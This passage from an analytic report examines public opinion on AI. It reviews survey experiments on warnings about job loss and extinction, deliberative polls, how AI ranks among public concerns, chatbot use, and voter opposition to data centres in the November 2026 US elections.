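So far the explanations have treated low concern as a mistake. It may instead be a sensible way to use one's time.

One reason is that forecasts conflict. A lorry driver who reads that 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk of automation, and then that only 9 per cent are, has learned little about what to do. She would need considerable expertise to judge which estimate is better, and experts disagree too.

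Another reason for calm is that someone who ignored earlier alarms, such as Wiener's warnings in 1950 or the common fear of computers in 1971, and got on with an ordinary career would usually have done well. This record is less reassuring than it looks, because jobs sometimes disappeared without layoffs, and the people who would have held them never knew. It also involves machines that could not write, program or hold a conversation. But it is a fair reason not to panic at each new forecast.

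Finally, one person can do little. Brauner and colleagues cite a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in which people felt powerless over AI and thought that governments and companies were driving it. Economists use the term rational ignorance for a decision not to learn about something because the knowledge would cost more than it is worth. Suppose losing her job would cost a worker £50,000, and a training course would cut the chance of that from 20 to 15 per cent. The course is then worth

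(0.20 − 0.15) × £50,000 = £2,500

to her, if she judges only by the average outcome. If it costs £4,000 in fees and lost wages, she is right to skip it. She also has little reason to spend her evenings finding out whether the true risk is 20 per cent or 25.

One voter who studies AI policy will almost never change an election, so it can be reasonable for each person to ignore the subject. But if every voter reasons this way, politicians have less reason to prepare for mass job losses, which can be bad for the country as a whole.

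The argument justifies not knowing whether one's job is safe, but not being confident that it is. A worker who sensibly chose not to study the question should say she is unsure, or give herself the same odds as anyone else in her position.

### Telling bias from reasonable inattention

An ordinary poll can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a biased person and a busy one may both say they aren't worried. Researchers would have to create situations where two such people would respond differently.

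| Test | If people are biased | If people are reasonably inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Workers estimate the risk of job loss for themselves and for a colleague with the same job and experience | They give themselves a lower risk | They give both about the same risk |
| Researchers offer workers a free and reliable estimate of their own risk | Many refuse it | Most accept it |
| Workers receive equally trustworthy news that is better or worse than they expected | They change their minds more for good news | They change their minds equally for both |
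| Researchers alter people's mood without telling them anything about AI | Their estimates of AI's risks change | Their estimates stay the same |

The comparison with a colleague is the easiest of these tests to run. German tax advisers have already judged their own occupation alongside their clerks' and did not exempt themselves. But the two occupations involve different work, so a colleague who does the same job would be a better comparison.

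The mood test has the most encouraging precedent, since Efendic and colleagues found that mood affected the link between perceived risk and benefit for other technologies. A positive result for AI would be strong evidence that feeling affects judgments of its risks, because a temporary good mood contains no information about AI. The result could still mean that anxious people exaggerate the danger, so researchers would also need to know whether the estimates rose or fell and how they compared with an independent forecast.

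A refusal of the free estimate is harder to interpret. The estimate saves a worker the work of finding out, so if she was only saving time, she should take it. If she refuses, she may be protecting her peace of mind, or she may doubt that anyone can predict her job prospects. Researchers could test this by also offering her an estimate for a stranger's job from the same source. If she reads the stranger's estimate but leaves her own unopened, doubt about the source can't be the reason.

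## Experiments that tell people about AI's consequences

If people overlook what AI could do to them because nobody has told them, telling them should change their survey answers. It could change what they believe will happen, how much they worry, or which policies they support, and one can change without the others. A clerk may accept that software will soon do her job but worry no more than before, because she is about to retire. Someone else may worry a great deal without thinking the government could help.

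### Warnings about jobs

Americans often blame immigration and trade for lost jobs. Baobao Zhang, the political scientist who surveyed them about AI with Allan Dafoe in 2018, ran three experiments to test whether they would do so less if they knew how much automation threatened their work. In all three, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people who saw evidence that automation was the bigger risk still opposed immigration and trade. The information corrected their view of how far automation threatened American jobs. But in *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Zhang says it did not make them more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology.

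The result for trade and immigration is weak evidence that people ignored the warning. Someone who learns that robots will take many jobs could reasonably want even less competition for the jobs that remain. The result for policies to prepare workers is stronger evidence, since more training is an obvious response to the warning.

Anil Menon and Zhang then tested whether making the threat seem closer would change people's views, surveying 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth, the control group, read no forecast. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not raise support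 for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

"No effect" here means no effect large enough to detect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two percentages near 50 was about 5.6 points. Combining the three forecast groups lowers it to about 4.6 points. The study could easily have missed a 3-point rise in support for a basic income.

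The only date that clearly raised worry about job loss was 2060, the most distant. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than a forecast of AI taking over within two years. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, according to the same article, presumably by an amount that chance could explain.

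Credibility alone can't explain why the dates had different effects. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the worry was about losing jobs within the next ten years. Someone who believed the machines would arrive in 2060 had no new reason to fear for her job before 2034. The text may have just reminded people of automation, and a believable date may have made them take the reminder seriously. Or the difference may be due to chance, since the experiment had several groups and several outcomes.

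Reassuring information can also change people's answers. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, where a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. A randomly selected group read what research had found about how automation had affected jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, Arntz and her colleagues describe that finding as zero net effect, meaning automation had created about as many jobs as it had destroyed. People who read this became less concerned.

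The effect on respondents' policy views depended on their prior beliefs and sometimes ran in opposite directions, which an average can hide. Suppose half the sample expected mass unemployment, the other half expected a boom in jobs, and everyone was told that AI would have no net effect on jobs. That is good news for the pessimists and bad news for the optimists. If support for retraining then fell by 10 points among the pessimists and rose by 10 among the optimists, the average change would be zero, even though everyone had paid attention. This could explain some of the missing policy effects in Zhang's experiments. A Japanese experiment planned for late 2026, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, will help by first asking respondents how many of every 100 workers have jobs highly exposed to AI.

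*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 British adults of working age were given generative AI to use. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and came to like it better. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though the first two results are what one would expect if admiration made people complacent. People can therefore want more protection for workers without feeling more threatened themselves. Perhaps trying the tool made participants think about other people's jobs, or perhaps they concluded that there would be more wealth to share.

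### Headlines about extinction

Some critics accept that warnings work but argue that talk of AI ending humanity distracts people from harm it already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing prejudice in hiring decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain.

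Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about catastrophe, another's were about present harms and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

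The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about a quarter of readers each moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale and could be due to chance.

The evidence on distraction was inconsistent. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the threshold. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could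 easily be due to chance. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe.

The experiments are decent evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people take other harms less seriously. They are weaker evidence about whether it draws attention away from those harms, because people rated each harm separately and didn't have to choose between them. Someone can rate two harms eight out of ten and only ever talk about one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments also leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators.

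In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the story to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. That fits with what Hoes and Gilardi found people most worried about. But the writers come from organisations with an interest in mobilising the public, such as the Seismic Foundation, and mobilising people takes more than raising their concern. Menon and Zhang also raised readers' concern about jobs, but those readers wanted no more from the government than before.

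### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard on extinction risk from AI. About 180 people attended the event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

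The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Kestin and Soares give more prominence to the median, which rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change. The median could only move by a whole range at a time, and 61 per cent of the audience gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

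| How much they had heard before | People | Went up (%) | Went down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means little. The comparison is also flawed because the organisers waited until after the event to ask attendees how much they had already heard. People shaken by the talk may have decided they had known less than they thought, which would produce some of the same pattern.

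People also became more confident in their estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, an increase of about eleven people.

This audience was unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Including those who agreed less strongly, 93 per cent already thought the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. An audience already inclined to worry may be easier to persuade than the public, or its views may shift less because its concern is already high.

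The study also had no control group, such as people who heard Soares speak on another subject and then answered the same questions. People who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt that they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. It seems unlikely that 29 people would have raised their estimates within an hour for no reason, so the event probably did change some answers, but it is unknown how many of those changes would have lasted a month. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results.

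### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls give people more time and usually present more than one side of the issue. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced reading, have them discuss the issue in small groups and let them question experts who disagree, then survey them again.

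The largest of these events on AI with available results took place in October 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid for a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave, and Stanford researchers ran it with 1,545 people in four countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports these changes.

| Country | AI has a positive impact, before (%) | After (%) | Had used a chatbot, before (%) | After (%) |
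|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | 64.2 | 73.6 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 71.3 |

People liked AI more after hearing its pros and cons. They remembered at least some of the cons, since agreement that chatbots copy the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. But they became less likely to think that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically.

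Participants may have become more positive about AI from using it rather than from the discussion. Many tried a chatbot for the first time around then, and Haslberger and colleagues found that using generative AI is enough to make people more positive about it. The 1,108 people in the control group are also an imperfect comparison. Only 39 per cent of those invited to the weekend took part and completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the controls, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from people willing to fill in another questionnaire.

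The topic matters too. Participants spent two days discussing 38 proposals for how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should act like humans or remember past conversations, but the proposals didn't cover who would lose work to chatbots. People who discuss how chatbots should behave have more or less accepted that there will be chatbots.

Participants in a 2022 Norwegian deliberative poll considered the government's use of AI in deciding where refugees should live, who should get help finding work and who should get parole. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* that people became more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses. The study had a control group, and the participants were fairly representative of the population even though most people invited declined, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor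 klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) by fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll.

More recent forums have found more conditional support. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum whose partners included Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks, but were open to this if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before acting. A month earlier, the same laboratory had brought Americans together to discuss regulation, including the regulation of AI at work. But its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the proposals concerned algorithms that make decisions about people, under a Colorado law. Using software to choose between job applicants raises different questions from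 using AI instead of hiring people.

None of these panels focused on Wiener's problem of what would happen if machines could do most people's work. Their results are evidence against the assumption that learning more about AI would necessarily make the public more frightened, but they don't show what people would think after a weekend discussing that problem.

### Beliefs, worry and policies

The table sets out what changed. A dash means that the published results summarised above don't include that outcome.

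| What people received | Beliefs | Worry | Support for policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that automation threatens jobs (Zhang) | Became more accurate | – | No change |
| A date for AI that can replace workers (Menon and Zhang) | Little change | Rose slightly | No change |
| Evidence that automation causes no net job loss (Arntz and colleagues) | – | Fell | Depended on earlier beliefs |
| Use of generative AI (Haslberger and colleagues) | Own risk unchanged | – | Rose for social policy |
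| Headlines about catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | Catastrophe rated more possible | – | – |
| A talk about extinction (Kestin and Soares) | Estimated risk rose | – | More strong agreement that it is a priority |

Beliefs seem to change most, especially beliefs about what the message describes. It is uncertain whether they change more than worry does, because few researchers measured both, and in Menon and Zhang's experiment worry changed slightly more than people's forecasts did. Policy views are the hardest to change. The Harvard result is only a partial exception, because people can call something a global priority without supporting a particular law or tax.

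### Why the effects are small

The simplest explanation is that these messages are short. American concern about AI rose by 14 points in eight months of 2023, so what people read or hear can evidently change their minds, but that took months of exposure rather than one paragraph. Still, longer events don't produce large changes. An hour-long event at Harvard moved the average estimate by 6 points, and a weekend of discussion moved opinion of AI's impact by between 4 and 9 points.

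Many people may also have already made up their minds. That would fit the Harvard audience, where the people who had heard the arguments before changed their views least. It would also fit the 2026 Annenberg survey, where people's expectations of AI were about as stable over several months as their reports of how often they used it.

In August 2024, 64 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs, so a text warning of job losses could convince only the other 36 per cent. If it changed the minds of one in ten of them, the total would rise by 3.6 points (0.1 × 36), too little for an experiment like Menon and Zhang's to detect reliably. On this account, telling people about job losses has a small effect because most had already noticed them, which counts against the suspicion that the public overlooks AI's consequences.

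Distrust may also matter, but Menon and Zhang did not test it. Researchers could test it by telling some readers that a forecast came from an AI company and others that the same forecast came from a trade union or a university. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found in discussions with the public that people adjust their level of concern when they hear what officials have done about a risk, but it warns that people can probably tell when reassurances are empty.

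People can also believe a warning and see no reason to act on it. *Beliefs about Bots* describes an experiment in which German tax advisers guessed how much of their own or their clerks' work machines could do, and were shown experts' estimates next to their guesses. These estimates don't predict job losses, so an adviser could accept them all and still sensibly keep her staff.

These explanations account better for the small changes in belief and worry than for the lack of change in policy views. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, worry about unemployment rose, but support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation did not. People worried about unemployment may prefer slowing technology to retraining or a basic income. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) found that people who were concerned about technology at work wanted to slow it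 down, but were hardly more likely than others to want compensation for those it harmed. This fits the polls of autumn 2026, in which about half of Americans supported a pause. But it doesn't explain why support for limiting automation didn't rise in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

Doubt about the government is another possibility. Arntz and her colleagues found that anxiety about automation was closely related to trust in government, especially in the United States. A worker who expects to lose her job but thinks the retraining scheme will be useless has no reason to support it, however well she understands the danger. She might still sign up for a course of her own choosing. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, shows people different videos and records which policies they support and whether they opt in to training.

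## Priorities, use, protest and votes

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without giving anything up. Their worry carries more weight if they think of it before anyone mentions AI, rank it above other worries, or change what they buy, use or vote for because of it.

### What people name unprompted

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) shows that hardly anyone named AI between January and July 2026. Gallup has no category for AI, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", reached 1 per cent in April and stayed below half a per cent in the other six months, which in July meant fewer than six people out of 1,200.

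Gallup may have counted some answers about AI in different categories. It could have put an answer that AI was taking people's jobs under unemployment, which 1 per cent named in July, and it puts unusual answers under "other", which had 4 per cent. Even if all of those people had been talking about AI, which is very unlikely, the total would be only about 5 per cent. In the same month, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership, and 12 per cent named immigration.

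The concern people express in other surveys may still be real, because far fewer people mention most worries when the interviewer doesn't name them. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) gives the share of Americans who say they are very concerned about various economic matters. The table compares its figures with Gallup's. All are from July 2026 except Pew's figure for AI, which comes from a survey of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October.

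| Subject | Very concerned when asked (%) | Named it as the most important problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Food and consumer prices (Gallup: cost of living) | 66 | 11 |
| Gasoline and energy prices (Gallup: fuel prices) | 60 | 2 |
| People unable to find jobs (Gallup: unemployment) | 44 | 1 |
| AI's role in the economy (Gallup: technology) | 50 | under 0.5 |

More than four in ten Americans were very concerned about people who couldn't find work, but only one in a hundred called unemployment the country's most important problem. Gallup's respondents named about 1.3 problems each, so an issue can trouble half the country and still rarely be mentioned if something else troubles people more.

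Even so, AI ranked below unemployment. It may have risen since, because Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, before most of the year's alarming news about AI.

### Where AI ranks

When pollsters do mention AI, it ranks in the middle of people's concerns. In the October survey, Pew Research Center found that 74 per cent of Americans were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices, 73 per cent about food and consumer goods prices, 69 per cent about healthcare and 66 per cent about housing. Fifty per cent were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, close to the 48 per cent for people being unable to find jobs and far above the 21 per cent for the stock market.

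An issue's rank also depends on how concerned people are about other issues. In January, before the United States' military conflict with Iran, only 43 per cent were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices. If half the public was already very concerned about AI then, AI ranked above energy in January and below it in October without any drop in concern about AI.

Chapman University in California surveys Americans about what frightens them. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, from the American radio programme Marketplace, reports that fears about AI entered the survey's top ten for the first time in 2026. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI harming the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which came 18th. AI replacing people at work ranked below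 its effects on politics and the economy, but in the top 25.

The programme's correspondent, David Brancaccio, concluded that people were worried about AI's effects on whole systems and not about robots stealing their jobs. The ranking can be read that way, but someone who dreads mass unemployment could reasonably say they fear AI hurting the economy. Ranks also don't show how far apart the answers are, so the difference between 7th place and 20th could be small.

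Still, replacement at work ranks surprisingly low, given that most Americans in the ABC poll of October 2026 saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. People can think something is likely without being frightened by it. Fear of AI in politics may also partly reflect distrust of politicians. Corrupt officials come first in Chapman's survey year after year, and people who already distrust politicians have an obvious reason to worry about what those politicians might do with AI.

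Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue in the November 2026 elections. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports a survey in which they picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. In April, 93 per cent picked inflation and the cost of living, 74 per cent the economy, and 6 per cent AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff gave nearly the same answers about AI.

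### Using AI without admiring it

Use of AI grew quickly while opinion of it stayed negative. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although a change in the question makes the exact rise uncertain. About a quarter used one every day. The next table shows what people used them for.

| Purpose | Share of adults (%) |
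|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42 |
| Tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38 |
| Fun or entertainment | 25 |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24 |
| Medical advice | 20 |
| News | 13 |
| Emotional support or advice | 10 |
| Companionship | 4 |

In most of these uses, the chatbot is a tool. Thirty per cent of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while only 8 per cent of adults said they helped their happiness. These answers are closer to the useful machine than to the awesome one in Robert Lee's 1963 survey of Americans.

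Use is weak evidence of admiration because some people have little choice but to use chatbots at work. The survey's 38 per cent of workers include anyone whose employer requires it, as well as anyone whose manager now expects work sooner because a chatbot could draft it. A worker may also start using AI for fear of falling behind colleagues who have become faster with it, although none of them has an advantage once they all use it. Usage figures would show only that the whole office had taken up AI.

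Other people use AI because a company has put it in front of them. Sixty per cent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which is more than use chatbots, and another 10 per cent weren't sure whether they did. Search engines show these summaries even to people who only wanted a list of websites. Some people may use AI every day without having any opinion of it as AI, because they don't know the product contains it. In 2018, most Americans didn't know that Google Search used AI.

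Use is a poor measure of admiration, because people also use things they distrust. In the same February survey, 71 per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least 20 per cent of adults must have both used chatbots and expected this. Among adults under 50, 57 per cent used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older people. Yet 48 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over.

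A 33-year-old mother from Farmington, Missouri, told the *Washington Post* that she found AI very useful for understanding a legal dispute over housing that she was struggling to handle alone. But she had also mistaken AI-generated videos for real ones and felt deceived, and she did not want her two children to use AI as a substitute for contact with people. The Czech news site iDNES.cz repeats her account.

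It isn't clear whether using AI makes people worry less. Marketplace reports that heavy users worried less in Chapman's survey, but Brancaccio couldn't tell whether use had reassured them or optimists had been more eager to use AI from the start. In a British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people came to like AI better after using it, which supports the first explanation. YouGov, however, found that frequent users were more worried about extinction, though age may account for some of the difference.

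### Opposition to data centres

Much of the organised opposition to the AI industry has been against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that companies need to develop and run AI. In the ABC poll of October 2026, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in the United States. According to iDNES.cz, 76 per cent of Democrats and about half of Republicans were opposed. Most people in both parties objected to having a data centre in their own area.

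Not wanting a large building near home cannot fully explain people's opposition to data centres, because the question in the ABC poll was about the country as a whole. But people who oppose data centres everywhere may still not be thinking about AI. A data centre in another county can raise electricity prices for everyone on the same power supply, and some people object to data centres' use of water and energy wherever they are built.

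Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the survey's researchers, reports that 65 per cent of 1,000 adults surveyed in August 2026 opposed data centres in their community. The survey provides the most direct evidence of respondents' motives because it asked them to explain their views in their own words.

| Reason given | Share (%) |
|---|---|
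| Harm to the environment | 28 |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15 |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13 |
| Higher utility bills | 10 |

The researchers give these as percentages of respondents but don't say whether that means everyone surveyed or only the opponents. If it means everyone, people who distrusted AI made up a fifth of the opponents (13 ÷ 65). Otherwise, they made up 13 per cent of the opponents, or about 8 per cent of all adults.

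Not all of these people feared that machines would outcompete them. To illustrate distrust, the researchers quote one respondent who did not mention work but wanted AI to be better regulated and "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale.

The environmental answers seem to be as much about local conditions as about the planet. One person feared that a data centre would drain the region's water reserves. Climate change was a low priority for voters that autumn. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 29 per cent called it extremely important to their vote, the lowest share of 11 topics, compared with 50 per cent each for the economy and healthcare.

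### The November 2026 elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that Talking Points Memo counted as limiting data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine. The count includes a Kansas ban on one type of battery storage, so the figure for data centres alone may be closer to 39 out of 40.

That record probably exaggerates how united the country is, since campaigners have little reason to pay for a ballot measure they expect to lose. But national exit polls also found strong opposition. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76 per cent of voters in an NBC News exit poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. This is higher than the 65 per cent in August, perhaps because people who vote differ from those who don't, or because the campaign had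 increased opposition.

Some of these voters probably knew that blocking data centres meant giving up local tax revenue. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) cites an earlier CBS News finding from that year that more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than thought they would be bad for it. Voting to give up money for local services is a stronger sign of conviction than answering a survey.

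Data centres also seem to have affected which candidates people chose, though it is hard to say how much. In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. CBS News reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, but American television networks often share their exit polls, so this may be the same finding.

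The congressional staff who had dismissed the issue in April were not necessarily wrong. They could pick only three issues, whereas a voter could call any number crucial. The economy, the price of fuel, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher among voters' concerns, according to Nazzaro and Frazin.

Voters who say that an issue was crucial may also be justifying a choice they would have made anyway. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, and most of them voted for Republican candidates. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25, but Democrats were more likely to be opponents to begin with. If the sample contained equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, about 39 per cent of opponents would be Democrats and 27 per cent Republicans, even if data centres had no effect on anyone's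 vote.

The researchers therefore controlled for party, ideology and demographics, and opponents were still more likely to say they intended to vote for Democrats. This is the best evidence that the issue won votes, but it comes from one survey taken more than two months before the election. Many Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres, so some people may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's opinion.

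The candidates' positions on data centres also became harder to tell apart. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", and an advocacy group found that Texas was still issuing some permits. Hinojosa promised to halt construction and won. Because both candidates by then claimed to oppose new data centres, her supporters may have doubted Abbott's sincerity or voted on other issues.

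In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Republican senator Jon Husted after a campaign that emphasised Husted's vote for tax breaks for data centre developers. Voters could object to those tax breaks without having a view on what the data centres were for.

### Electricity, land and work

Advocates explained the result in different ways, each suited to their own cause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", along with rising energy prices. The president of Climate Power, an environmental group, said the issue had defined affordability for people. The president of the League of Conservation Voters blamed the tax breaks in Ohio.

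The previous year's elections support the affordability explanation. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms Over 2026 Midterms* (2025) reports that electricity costs became a key issue in the governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia, and that Democrats unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission. Georgia Power had raised its bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, and was proposing to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mainly to supply data centres. One woman who voted for the Democrats said affordable prices mattered most to her.

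Those voters could have been just as angry if the data centres had been steelworks. Besides data centres, analysts attributed the higher bills to the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it against extreme weather.

By 2026, people's opinion of AI itself also seems to have played some part in their views on data centres. CBS News found in its exit poll that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. In the states whose results it published, majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed, which would be surprising if people objected only to losing farmland or living next to a noisy building.

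The link between the two opinions could have other causes. A family that blames a data centre for its electricity bill may come to dislike AI because of the bill. Democrats were also more negative about both AI and data centres, so party could explain some of the link. Neither the published exit poll results nor the August survey rules this out.

A survey experiment could separate the motives better. Researchers would describe the same proposed building to everyone, with the same noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, but tell one randomly chosen group that it would run AI and another that it would store films and family photographs. To isolate the fear of being outcompeted, they could tell a third group that it would run AI for medical research and a fourth that it would run AI to do office work.

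Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from the people who distrusted AI in the August survey. Their answers suggest that concern about machines outcompeting people is a minor motive for opposing data centres. It may matter more than it appears to, because someone who mentions water in answer to an open question may leave out other reasons. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of adults opposed new data centres and 65 per cent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, so at least 30 per cent must have done both. Many opponents therefore believe AI threatens jobs, even though few seem to give that as their reason.

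Blocking data centres would be a poor way to protect jobs. Ohio's ban can keep new ones out of the state, but it can't stop an insurance company in Cleveland from replacing its clerks with software that runs in Virginia. Some people who feared for their jobs may still have voted for the ban because data centres were the part of AI they could vote against.
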